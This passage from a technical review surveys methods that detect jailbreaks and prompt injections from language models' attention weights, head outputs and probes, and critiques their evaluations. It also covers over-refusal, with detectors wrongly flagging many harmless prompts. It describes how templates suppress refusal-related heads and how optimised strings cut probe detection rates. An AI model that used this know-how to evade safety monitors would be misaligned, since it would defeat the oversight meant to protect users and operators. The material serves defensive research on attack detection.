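The training data consisted of 1,400 jailbreaks from TrustLLM, a public test collection, and 4,500 harmless prompts that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia articles. For testing, Siska and Sankaran used 269 known jailbreaks that other researchers had collected from social media and forums. They also used a group of language models to generate 577 new variants of these, with one model criticising the drafts until they improved. The harmless test prompts were 2,000 information-seeking questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

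The paper compares the attention-based detector with random forests trained on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) and with GPT-4 as a judge. It reports F1 at thresholds where precision is above 0.99. The recall figures in the table are derived from F1, assuming precision is exactly 0.99.

| Detector | F1, known jailbreaks | F1, new jailbreaks | Recall, known | Recall, new |
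|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | 0.20 | 0.41 | 11% | 26% |
| Sentence Transformer embeddings | 0.76 | 0.74 | 62% | 59% |
| OpenAI ada-2 embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 | 74% | 51% |
| AttentionDefense with Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 76% | 76% |
| AttentionDefense with Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 | 45% | 45% |
| GPT-4 without safety training | 0.90 | 0.86 | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-4 with safety training | 0.99 | 0.97 | 99% | 95% |

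With Phi-2, the detector caught about 438 of the 577 new jailbreaks. Its precision was above 0.99, so it flagged at most 4 of the 2,000 harmless questions. Its recall on the new jailbreaks was 25 points higher than the ada-2 classifier's, a difference too large to be chance.

Siska and Sankaran conclude that attention generalises better than embeddings, but only one of their embedding classifiers, the one using ada-2, did much worse on the new jailbreaks. The Sentence Transformer classifier lost 2 points of F1, and the one using word frequencies improved. The attention-based detector also had an advantage, because they tried it with 15 system prompts and chose the best by its results on the new jailbreaks. The embedding classifiers read no system prompt, so they had no equivalent choice. Siska and Sankaran also don't mention a separate set of prompts for choosing thresholds.

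The result for Phi-3.5-mini is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Microsoft had trained this model for safety, and it refused 41% of the new jailbreaks, while Phi-2 refused 8% and often produced harmful or nonsensical text. If attention to safety instructions keeps a model safe, that attention should be easier to measure in a model that follows such instructions. Siska and Sankaran suggest that safety training may make a model less suitable for this kind of detection. The two models also differ in size and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

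Siska and Sankaran say the main limitation is the dependence on one system prompt. If its wording is poor, harmless and malicious prompts produce similar weights. The pair of the two longest instructions had the lowest F1. Any change to the system prompt also means generating the training data again. A developer would therefore probably keep a fixed system prompt for the detector and a separate one for the chatbot. But then the detector measures whether a prompt draws Phi-2's attention away from a sentence that the chatbot never receives.

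### Short questions and long templates

The harmless test prompts may make the task too easy. One asks how old the actress who played Matilda is now, while the published example of a jailbreak is a chatty message of more than 100 words to a programmer. A detector could separate these by length or style without recognising a template.

Length matters because a head's attention weights add up to 1 over all the tokens it can attend to. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 20-token system prompt would get two thirds of it when followed by a 10-token question, but only 4% when followed by a 480-token templated prompt, even if the template contained only harmless text such as a recipe. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, but extra text usually leaves less for the system prompt. Normalising within each prompt would cancel a drop that reduces all the weights by the same proportion.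 It wouldn't remove every effect of length, because attention can also depend on the distance between tokens, and a longer prompt puts the system prompt further from the generated token.

The ada-2 comparison doesn't rule out length as the explanation. Both classifiers had the same training data, but attention weights may simply measure length more consistently than embeddings do. A classifier that only counted words would show how much of the 0.86 comes from length, but Siska and Sankaran don't report one.

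Some of the jailbreaks also look mislabelled. The message to the programmer is only a request for tips on collecting data from websites, with no attempt to override instructions and nothing obviously harmful. If many of the 577 new jailbreaks are like this, the ada-2 classifier correctly passed some of them, and part of AttentionDefense's lead comes from false alarms.

Earlier work gives another reason to suspect that attention patterns reflect style or topic. Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, looked for the attention heads that BERT, an older language model, needed to classify a given text. Usually 20 to 40 of its 144 heads were enough. The set of heads depended strongly on the class, such as whether a film review was positive, and only weakly on whether someone had altered the text to fool the model. Their detector reached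 80% to 90% accuracy after they added other features, such as how the classification changed when they swapped active heads for inactive ones. Attention patterns therefore helped detect attacks, but most of the variation in them was unrelated to attacks.

### What averaged attention maps show

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, compared the attention weights of jailbreaks and harmless prompts in three chat models. An attention map is a grid with the weight from every token to every earlier token. For each layer, they averaged the maps over all heads and all prompts of one kind, then subtracted:

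$$\Delta A = \bar{A}_{\text{jailbreak}} - \bar{A}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The differences appeared only in particular places on the grid. Kadali and Papalexakis take this as a sign that jailbreaks redirect attention towards specific instruction or control tokens.

The averaged maps can't support that reading, because the 40th token is a different word in every prompt. A bright spot at position 40 shows that attention there differed on average, but not which words drew it. The researchers also padded shorter prompts to a common length, so the difference map may partly show where the text ends if the two groups differ in length. Averaging over heads can also hide a real effect. If one head out of 32 moved 0.32 of its attention elsewhere, the average would change by only 0.01. The researchers compared the maps by eye, so it isn't clear how large a difference two random groups of harmless prompts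 would produce.

Their detector classifies prompts by the combined outputs of a layer's attention heads, or by the output of the whole layer, rather than by attention weights. An earlier detector in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) did the same, with 240 prompts for one model and 400 for another. High F1 scores from such detectors are therefore no evidence that attention weights alone are enough to flag a templated prompt.

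Kadali and Papalexakis also used the detector to interrupt jailbreaks. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training and skipped any layer whose output had an estimated jailbreak probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention part of a layer stopped 61 and disrupted 8, so a jailbreak's effect doesn't seem to depend on attention alone. The counts of stopped jailbreaks are generous because they include garbled answers, and the paper doesn't compare the method with skipping layers at random. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked used a persona or role-play, which are among the most common kinds of adversarial template.

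*Attention Slipping* (2025) proposes that a jailbreak lowers a model's attention to the harmful request rather than to its safety instructions. It measures this by dividing the attention on the request during an attack by the attention on it beforehand, though adding text can also lower this ratio. *DETAM* (2025) reports that the model attends much more to the user's actual request, relative to the jailbreak text, when a defence succeeds than when it fails. AttentionDefense can't detect either pattern directly because it discards the weights on the user's prompt.

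*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) traced which parts of a model matter most when a jailbreak works. The most important parts attended to the system prompt, the request and the jailbreak text all at once. This is more consistent with the model weighing competing instructions than with it no longer attending to its safety rules. A model could also keep attending to a rule and still break it, since an attention weight doesn't show how the model uses the information.

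### Prompt injection is a different problem

Several detectors use attention weights to look for prompt injections rather than harmful requests. The injected instructions may be in the user's prompt, or in a web page or e-mail that the model reads during a task. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an injection by comparing an input with a higher-priority instruction. A system prompt ranks above a user's prompt, which ranks above the result of a tool such as a web search. An input can contain an instruction that conflicts with the higher-priority one, an instruction that agrees with it, or neither.

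This definition does not depend on whether a request is harmful. If a shop's system prompt says to answer in under 50 words, a perfect injection detector would flag a customer's request for a 200-word answer, which conflicts with that higher-priority instruction but harms nobody. The detector could pass a request for help with a burglary, because that request may not conflict with anything in the system prompt.

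AlignSentinel takes the attention weight from each input token to each token of the higher-priority instruction, in every head of every layer. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives 1,024 numbers for each pair of tokens. One version averages these numbers over all the pairs and passes the result to a small neural network. The other passes each pair's numbers through part of the network before averaging, so that averaging doesn't hide a few unusual pairs. AttentionDefense's main limitation is that it must be retrained for each system prompt. AlignSentinel avoids this because both versions average over pairs, so they work with a system prompt of any length.

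Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a test covering 80 chatbots and other AI assistants in eight fields, such as coding and shopping. They trained their detector on eight assistants in each field and tested it on the other two. For injections in the user's prompt, both versions had error rates of at most 1% in every field when using Qwen3-8B's attention weights. *Attention Tracker* (2024), an older detector based on attention weights, missed between 49% and 95% of the same injections. It flagged at most 2% of harmless inputs, so it might have caught more injections with a different threshold.

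The same model generated AlignSentinel's training and test data, which probably made the test easier. On IHEval, a test from another team, the better version missed 4% to 10% of conflicting user prompts and flagged up to 6% of those that didn't conflict, depending on the language model. It made almost no errors on injections in tool results.

AlignSentinel's data includes harmless inputs built like attacks, which the AttentionDefense test lacks. To make a user prompt, Jia and colleagues added constraints that either agreed with the system prompt or opposed it. Both kinds of prompt contain similarly worded instructions, so a detector can't tell them apart by the presence or length of an instruction. The detector worked better with three classes than when it only had to separate conflicting inputs from the rest. Attention weights can thus distinguish an attack from similar harmless text when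 the attack conflicts with an instruction and the training data contains both kinds of text. For adversarial templates, the equivalent of these harmless inputs would be the harmless templated prompts in WildTeaming's data.

### When attention signals fail to transfer

Attention Tracker has had the kind of independent testing that AttentionDefense hasn't. It starts from the same idea of distraction. For each head, it adds up the attention from the last token to the user's instruction, $A(I)$, and to the data the model has to process, $A(D)$, and calculates a focus score:

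$$FS = \frac{A(I)}{A(I)+A(D)}$$

The detector uses attention heads whose focus score drops clearly during an attack. For each of these heads, the average score on harmless examples minus four standard deviations must exceed the average on attacks plus four standard deviations. For example, a head that averages 0.80 on harmless examples with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.50 on attacks with a standard deviation of 0.04, would qualify because 0.68 is more than 0.66. The detector then averages the focus scores of the selected heads and flags an input if the result is low.

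Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested Attention Tracker on five language models in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, which was sponsored by the security company HiddenLayer. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random attack gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless input, so guessing gives 0.5. Attention Tracker averaged 0.97 on short prompts but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, a test in which an AI assistant reads long tool results such as bank records. The AgentDojo figure is rough because it comes from 51 examples.

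The AgentDojo inputs were much longer, and the focus scores of attacks and harmless inputs largely overlapped. The direction of the shift was also less consistent. In one of the models, Qwen2 1.5B, about 42% of the heads attended more to the user's instruction during an AgentDojo attack, though for many heads the direction was uncertain. Attention Tracker ignores these heads because it detects only drops in attention.

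Kawasaki and Lee's own version weights every head by how well it separates attacks from harmless inputs, whichever way its attention moves. Its average AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.94 after training on other AgentDojo examples, but only 0.62 to 0.65 after training on any of the other three datasets. Attention Tracker scored 0.62. The attention weights contained a usable signal, but the signal in long tool results differed from the one in short prompts. If adversarial templates behave the same way, a detector trained on one family could fail on another.

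Kawasaki and Lee's results offer some support for Siska and Sankaran's view that attention generalises well. When tested on a dataset other than the one it had trained on, their attention-based detector averaged 0.79, while a classifier using the model's final-layer hidden state averaged 0.58. They suggest that attention weights contain less information about specific words, which leaves less to memorise. However, they did not test hidden states from earlier layers, which might have done better.

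Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, examined whether attention signals depend on an attack's success. They tested 2,000 injections on each of two models, formatted like the 1,000 harmless inputs used for comparison. Attention Tracker's AUROC was 0.949 and 0.887 for injections that the models obeyed, but 0.691 and 0.636 for those they didn't. A detector trained only to recognise that an injection was present had a higher AUROC for the injections that the models didn't obey.

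One explanation is that a model has to draw on the planted text to follow it, which raises its attention to that text. But the two groups may also differ in wording, because Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that added text presenting the planted instruction as authoritative.

If attention does track whether an attack succeeds, a detector should use the attention of the model it protects. AttentionDefense uses Phi-2's instead. A template that works on a large chatbot but not on Phi-2 might barely change Phi-2's attention, while one that shifts only Phi-2's attention would raise an alarm even though the chatbot would have refused. Using the main model's attention can take much more memory, however. Kawasaki and Lee found that storing full attention maps for a 2,048-token input raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes.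 Both their detector and AttentionDefense need the weights from only one token, so a better implementation could avoid most of that increase.

### Harmless templates and other languages

Nobody appears to have replicated AttentionDefense, or tested it on harmless templated prompts or in languages other than English. The lack of tests on harmless templated prompts matters most for the hypothesis. If a template shifts attention by itself, a harmless request inside it should produce much the same weights as a harmful one, and the detector would flag both.

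A change of language could affect the weights. Some tokenizers split Bengali script into far more tokens than English, so a short Bengali question may look like a much longer prompt to the detector. The system prompt would presumably stay in English, and the switch between languages might change how much attention it gets, in both harmless and harmful prompts. If so, a threshold set on English prompts would be wrong for Bengali ones.

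The choice of layer could matter too. *Soteria* (2025) located the attention heads most closely tied to particular languages in Llama 3.1 8B. These heads were mostly in layers 12 to 20 for English, Chinese, Hindi and other languages with more data, but in layers 28 to 31, at the end of the model, for low-resource languages. AttentionDefense reads only the last layer, so the heads it uses may behave differently for a low-resource language. This evidence is indirect because Phi-2 is a different model and *Soteria* didn't measure the detection of harmful prompts.

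*Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a suitable test for detectors that read a model's internals. It includes prompts in Zulu, 850 harmful requests with and without an adversarial suffix, and harmless prompts chosen to be difficult. Running AttentionDefense on the 850 pairs would show whether it reacts to the request or to the suffix. Running it on harmless requests with and without the same suffixes would show how many false alarms the suffixes cause.

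## What do the outputs of attention heads reveal about a templated prompt?

An attention weight shows where a head draws information from, but not what it passes on. Suppose one user asks "How do I kill a process?" and another asks "How do I kill a person?" At the end of each question, a head might put 30% of its weight on "kill" and 70% on the last word. A detector that reads only those weights would get the same numbers for both questions. The head's outputs would differ, because each output is the sum of the words' value vectors, scaled by those weights, and "process" and "person" have different value vectors.

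Head outputs are also easier to feed to a classifier than attention weights, whose number grows with the length of the prompt. To keep its input at a fixed size, AttentionDefense discarded the weights on the user's text. A head output always has the same length (128 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B), and at the last token it can combine information from the whole prompt.

### The refusal direction

A list of 128 numbers means little by itself, so researchers need something to compare it with. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, use the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. They run the model on harmful prompts that it refuses and on harmless ones, and record its hidden state at the end of each instruction. They then average each group and subtract:

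$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Dividing the difference by its length leaves only its direction. If the harmful prompts averaged (3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0) and the refusal direction (1, 0), so only the first number would matter. The best layer for finding this direction was layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B and layer 14 of 32 in Llama-2 7B.

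A head's score is the inner product of its output with the refusal direction. Because the output is a weighted sum, the score can be split into one contribution per token:

$$s_h = o_h \cdot r_h = \sum_j a_j\,(v_j \cdot r_h)$$

Here $r_h$ is the refusal direction converted into the head's own coordinates. In the example above, suppose $v_j \cdot r_h$ is 0.5 for "kill", −0.4 for "process" and 2.0 for "person". The head's score is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.13 for the first question and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.55 for the second, even though the attention weights are the same.

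For heads in earlier layers, Yin and colleagues trace the direction backwards through the heads in between. This method leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately and hold 60% to 70% of a model's parameters. The scores are therefore estimates of what each head contributes to refusal.

### Heads that templates suppress or strengthen

Yin and colleagues studied which heads change when an attack works. They started with about 10,000 attacks on each model, which used templates, computer-optimised strings of characters or long runs of example conversations. They kept an attack only if the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one. That left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3 8B, so the findings may not hold for the many attacks that failed.

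They compared a head's scores on two groups of prompts with the overlap coefficient:

$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x),\, p_2(x)\big)\,dx$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the distributions of the scores. The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. For two bell curves of the same width, an overlap of 0.5 means that the averages are about 1.35 standard deviations apart.

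The researchers counted a head as responding to harm if its scores on harmless prompts and plain harmful ones overlapped by less than 0.5. They then compared scores on plain harmful prompts with scores on disguised versions of the same prompts. If these overlapped by more than 0.5, they classed the head as stable. Otherwise, they classed it by whether the disguise lowered or raised its average score.

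| Model | Pairs | Heads examined | Stable | Suppressed by attacks | Strengthened by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 378 | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama-3 8B | 176 | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-3 70B | 40 | 1,728 | 200 | 62 | 83 |

In the two smaller models, more than 60% of the suppressed heads are in the first four layers, while the strengthened heads are mostly in layers 5 to 12. The pattern is similar in the 70B model, though 40 pairs is a small sample for classifying 1,728 heads.

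Splitting the scores by token showed that the words of the harmful request contributed about equally to both types of head. The words of the template lowered the scores of the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised those of the strengthened heads by about as much. So the early heads still respond to the request, but the template's contribution outweighs the request's. In causal tests, suppressing a few of the early heads was enough to make the models answer requests they normally refuse, and suppressing the middle-layer heads weakened the remaining signal without removing it.

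Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks bypass a model's refusal without erasing its recognition of harm. The causal tests support the first half of this claim well, but the second half is less certain because the remaining signal is weaker than the word "robust" suggests. In Llama-2's middle layers, the heads' average score magnitude was 0.397 for plain harmful prompts and 0.222 for disguised ones, a fall of 44%. In Llama-3 8B, it fell by 28%. This average also ignores whether scores are positive or negative, so it counts heads that push against refusal as active.

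The strengthened heads may be reacting partly to the template itself. They also respond to plain harmful requests, which the first sorting step required. But their extra activity during an attack comes from the template's words, and all the harmless prompts in the comparison came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. A harmless request in the same template might activate these heads just as much.

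The number of heads of each type also depends heavily on the cut-off. With an overlap cut-off of 0.4 instead of 0.5, Llama-3 8B has 7 suppressed and 8 strengthened heads. With a cut-off of 0.6, it has 45 and 51. The two types may therefore be the ends of a continuous range rather than separate kinds of head.

### A detector without training

If a template leaves part of the signal intact, a detector could read that part before the model answers. Yin and colleagues built one that works in three steps:

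1. It projects each component's output at the end of the prompt onto the refusal direction, and converts the result to standard deviations above that component's average for harmless prompts.
2. It keeps only components whose scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlap by less than 0.3.
3. It averages the $m$ highest scores and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

Because the detector uses the highest scores, it can still catch a harmful prompt when a template suppresses some components, as long as enough others stay active. Yin and colleagues call the detector training-free because building it involves no gradient descent, but it needs labelled prompts to find the refusal direction, select the components, and choose $m$ and the threshold.

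The detector isn't limited to the strengthened heads. It has 1,055 candidate components for Llama-3 8B, which has only 1,024 attention heads, so the candidates must include other parts of the model or the same heads at several positions. The detector averages 875 of these candidates for Llama-3 8B, but only 38 of 952 for Google's Gemma-2 27B. Its scores therefore can't show how much of the detection comes from the heads in the causal tests.

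The table gives macro-F1 on eight of the ten test sets. The two "Llama-3" columns compare the detector with checking whether Llama-3 8B refuses. Gradient Cuff and CAST, which Yin and colleagues ran on Qwen-7B, are two other methods that need no training.

| Test set | Llama-3, own refusals | Llama-3, detector | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | Qwen-7B, detector | Qwen-7B, Gradient Cuff | Qwen-7B, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
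| SALAD-Bench (attacks) | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.987 | 0.873 | 0.705 |
| WildJailbreak (templates) | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.978 | 0.912 | 0.923 | 0.784 | 0.945 |
| HarmBench, disguised | 0.864 | 0.891 | 0.922 | 0.836 | 0.919 | 0.840 | 0.704 |
| HarmBench, plain | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.991 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.969 | 0.662 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 0.995 | 0.893 | 0.646 |
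| WildGuard's test set | 0.799 | 0.820 | 0.887 | 0.867 | 0.775 | 0.724 | 0.614 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.737 | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.808 | 0.676 | 0.531 | 0.475 |
| ToxicChat | 0.584 | 0.804 | 0.707 | 0.824 | 0.640 | 0.478 | 0.224 |
| Weighted average (ten sets) | 0.797 | 0.888 | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.856 | 0.741 | 0.611 |

The other two sets are versions of Aegis, on which the Qwen-7B detector scored 0.872 and 0.818, again ahead of Gradient Cuff and CAST.

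On Llama-3 8B, the detector has a slightly higher average than WildGuard, but only because of ToxicChat. WildGuard did better on all three sets of disguised prompts. The detector beat Qwen3Guard on those three sets, even though it adds almost no computation.

The detector did much worse on Llama-2, one of the models in which Yin and colleagues had studied the mechanism. Its weighted average of 0.752 was still well above the 0.664 for Llama-2's own refusals, but much of the gain came from ToxicChat, where macro-F1 rose from 0.543 to 0.788. Among the three sets of attacks, the detector beat the refusals on SALAD-Bench (0.649 against 0.581) but did slightly worse on the disguised HarmBench prompts (0.797 against 0.832) and on WildJailbreak (0.880 against 0.885).

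### False alarms on harmless prompts

The best evidence that the detector recognises more than the template comes from WildJailbreak, the test set from *WildTeaming at Scale*, which has 2,000 harmful templated prompts and 210 harmless ones. Yin and colleagues say that all their test sets are half harmful, but the size they list, 2,210, matches the original mix. With either mix, a detector that flagged every prompt would have a macro-F1 below 0.5. The detector scored 0.943, so it must have let most of the harmless prompts through, which nobody has shown for AttentionDefense.

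The high scores on SALAD-Bench and the disguised HarmBench prompts are weaker evidence. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so the harmless half of that test must come from another source. If the harmless prompts are not templated, a detector could separate the two halves by recognising templates. SALAD-Bench makes up 39% of the test prompts, so it strongly affects the weighted average.

Yin and colleagues report a false positive rate for only one set, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, which consists of harmless prompts that safety systems often refuse. On Llama-3 8B, the detector wrongly flagged 58% of them, while the model refused 67%, CAST flagged 71% and Gradient Cuff flagged 95%. The detector had the lowest rate, but a chat service that blocked everything it flagged would still turn away many people with legitimate questions on sensitive subjects.

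Ordinary users may also trigger more false alarms than developers expect. In *Beyond AUROC*, researchers set the threshold of a linear probe on Llama-2's internal vectors so that it flagged 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training chatbots. At that threshold, the probe flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. Yin and colleagues' detector is different but also needs a threshold, which they chose to maximise F1 on a validation set rather than to limit false alarms on real traffic.

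### AISA trains a probe for each head

The refusal direction is only one of many directions in which a head's output can vary. In *AISA*, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) instead train a linear probe to learn the best direction for each head. They tried attaching probes at 15 places in each layer of a Llama 3.1 8B model without safety training. Head outputs gave the lowest accuracy of the 15 when averaged over all heads, but the best individual heads gave the highest, so a detector's accuracy depends heavily on which heads it reads.

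AISA takes the output of each head at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. A separate probe for each head turns that output into a probability that the prompt is harmful.

Song and colleagues rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on a validation set, keep the best 16, and average the probabilities from those 16 probes. Each probe has 128 weights and one constant, so the detector has 2,064 learned numbers in total.

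Suppose a template fools 4 of the 16 heads, which give a probability of 0.2, while the other 12 give 0.9. The average is

$$q = \frac{12 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.2}{16} = 0.725$$

and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag the prompt. In this example, a template would have to fool at least 10 of the 16 heads to get through.

The last token is a good place to read the signal because the heads tend to give similar estimates there. In the middle of a harmful prompt, their estimates vary with the words they have just processed, but they converge at the fixed marker tokens that end the user's turn. Song and colleagues didn't see the same convergence for harmless prompts, possibly because those have less in common with one another.

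Song and colleagues trained the probes on about 8,400 prompts from four sources, half of them harmful. One source is WildJailbreak, so the training data included harmless templated prompts. Another covers nine types of algorithmic attack, including role-play, encoded text and requests disguised as programming tasks. The researchers attribute half of AISA's success to this collection, because every method they trained did better with it than with the larger Aegis 2 dataset.

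### AISA against nine other detectors

Song and colleagues compared AISA with nine detectors on 13 test sets. They report accuracy for eight of the detectors and only a ranking measure for the ninth. Their headline result is that AISA on Llama-2 13B beat OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in mean accuracy, 92.05% to 92.00%. But five of the 13 sets come from the same sources as AISA's training data, and one of those five is the other four combined. The second column of the table averages the remaining eight sets.

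| Detector | Eight other test sets | WildJailbreak | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISA on Llama-2 13B | 94.0% | 85.4% | 95.1% | 99.0% |
| AISA on Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1% | 87.3% | 92.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.0% | 93.3% | 90.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 93.5% | 79.2% | 92.4% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.8% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 94.7% |
| GradSafe | 92.2% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| Jailbreak-Classifier | 83.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% | 88.0% |
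| NemoGuard JailbreakDetect | 79.3% | 68.5% | 67.3% | 86.3% |
| SPDetector | 68.0% | 52.2% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 48.9% | 46.3% | 55.6% | 100.0% |

AISA and GPT-5 mini are therefore about equal on prompts from other sources. This is still a strong result for AISA, which adds just 2,064 numbers to a model that has to process the prompt anyway. GradSafe, which analyses the model's gradients and needs almost no training data, scores within two points of both.

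XSTest and OKTest measure how often a detector wrongly flags harmless prompts that look suspicious. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful ones, while OKTest has 300 harmless prompts. On OKTest, AISA wrongly flagged 3 prompts and GPT-5 mini flagged 10. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none, but it also caught only 20% of HarmBench's harmful prompts.

OKTest is not a fully independent test of AISA, because AISA's training data includes prompts from PHTest, which Song and colleagues describe as a larger version of OKTest. On one of their own test sets, which mixes 78 harmless PHTest prompts with 78 forbidden questions, AISA was only 78% to 79% accurate with most of the models, so it still had trouble separating harmful requests from merely sensitive ones.

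AISA did worse than GPT-5 mini on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts inside adversarial templates. With Llama-2 13B, its accuracy was 85.4%, which means 322 errors. At least 112 of these were harmful prompts it missed, because only 210 prompts were harmless. Flagging every prompt would have given 90.5% accuracy. Song and colleagues don't give the false positive rate, so AISA might have passed nearly all the harmless prompts or flagged many of them.

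AISA also uses its score to steer the main model towards a refusal. It doesn't change the answer when the score is below 0.4, and it forces a refusal when the score is above 0.85. When Song and colleagues reduced the lower limit to 0.15, Llama 3.1 8B refused 47 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts instead of 14. Some of those refusals would have happened without AISA, but the increase shows that the number of false alarms is sensitive to this limit.

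### Do the heads recognise harm?

Song and colleagues interpret AISA's signal as a safety awareness that models acquire before anyone trains them to refuse. They compared the probes' weights across versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including one without safety training and one trained on forbidden material. For many heads, the weights pointed in similar directions, often with a cosine similarity above 0.265, which two random lists of 128 numbers would rarely exceed.

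This shows that further training left much of the original model's structure in place. But all the versions started from the same model, and the researchers trained every probe on the same prompts, so probes for a prompt's length, or for whether it is a question, would probably look similar across the versions too. Training such probes would show whether the similarity is specific to harm.

An earlier study, *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, illustrates how a detector can score well by recognising an attack's style. The study stacked the attention outputs for many prompts into a three-dimensional block (prompts, tokens and vector entries). It then used tensor decomposition, which summarises a large block of numbers with a few patterns, to give each prompt a short list of numbers. A classifier used that list to predict whether the prompt was a jailbreak.

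In the best layer of GPT-J, an older open model, a random forest reached an F1 of 94.5 using the outputs of the attention heads, compared with 79.2 using the output of the whole layer. But attention outputs did worse in GPT-J's final layer, where a linear classifier scored 77.1 with them and 93.3 with the whole layer's output. The study's samples were small, and its other model, Mamba-2, has no attention heads. The study also combined all the heads in a layer, so its results don't isolate what any single head contributes.

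The prompts came from a public jailbreak collection that Song and colleagues also used. In their tests, Prompt Guard 2 was 99% accurate on that collection but caught only 8% of the plain harmful requests in SorryBench. A detector can evidently do very well on the collection without being good at recognising harm.

Kadali and Papalexakis later extended their method to versions of Llama and Mistral. They caution that a layer whose outputs separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak. Yin and colleagues ran causal tests, but these concern refusal. A model can refuse a harmless prompt and answer a harmful one, so a signal that controls refusal isn't necessarily a reliable measure of harm.

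### Attackers who know about the detector

Yin and colleagues describe their detector as having strong adversarial robustness, but they tested it against attacks meant to fool the chat model, not the detector. Song and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker doesn't know which defence is in place. They also left out attacks that add optimised strings of characters, because these take a lot of computation to produce and simple filters can often stop them. Neither team tested an attacker who tries to keep the detector's score low while still getting the chat model to answer.

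Such attacks have worked against other internal detectors. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that attackers who knew everything about the detector and optimised a prompt for both goals at once reduced the detection rates of existing detectors to nearly zero. The paper proposes a competing detector, so its researchers had an interest in showing that existing ones fail. Their detector has problems with false alarms. When *Beyond AUROC* set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless Dolly prompts, it flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model.

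*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports results for a linear probe that detects prompt injections in one layer of Qwen3-4B. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe caught all of them. After the researchers added a string of text optimised to evade the probe, it caught 47.5%, and the model still obeyed the injections. The percentages could come from a test of as few as 40 prompts, so they are rough, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance.

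AISA relies on 16 heads, while the detector from Yin and colleagues averages hundreds of components for most models, so AISA might be easier to fool. But a prompt has to fool most of AISA's heads at once and still leave the model able to understand the request. Suppressing the heads that detect harm would make the attack less useful if the model also needs them to give a useful answer, though nobody has tested whether it does.

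An attacker also needs a way to find out how the detector scores a prompt. This is straightforward with an open model and published probes. With a closed service, the attacker would have to learn from which prompts it blocks, or prepare the attack on a similar open model and hope it transfers.

A second detector that reads only the text can catch some of the attacks that fool a probe. In the test on Qwen3-4B, a text classifier from Protect AI caught 62.5% of the injections before the researchers added the optimised string and 60% afterwards. Running both detectors would have caught at least 60% of the altered injections, but it would also have produced false alarms from each. An attacker who knew about the two detectors could optimise a string to fool both.

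## Does a model's internal signal of harm carry over to low-resource languages?

A probe or refusal direction learned from English prompts works in Swahili only if harmful Swahili prompts change a model's hidden states much as harmful English ones do. If they do, a developer could build a Swahili detector from thousands of labelled English prompts and very few Swahili ones. Studies published in 2026 appear to disagree. Some found that the signal of harm carries over almost intact to low-resource languages, while others found that most of it disappears.

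### Harm scores in 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in English and in machine translations into 22 other languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages, and 43.9% in six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They refused about 1% of the harmless prompts in the high-resource languages and 10% in the low-resource ones.

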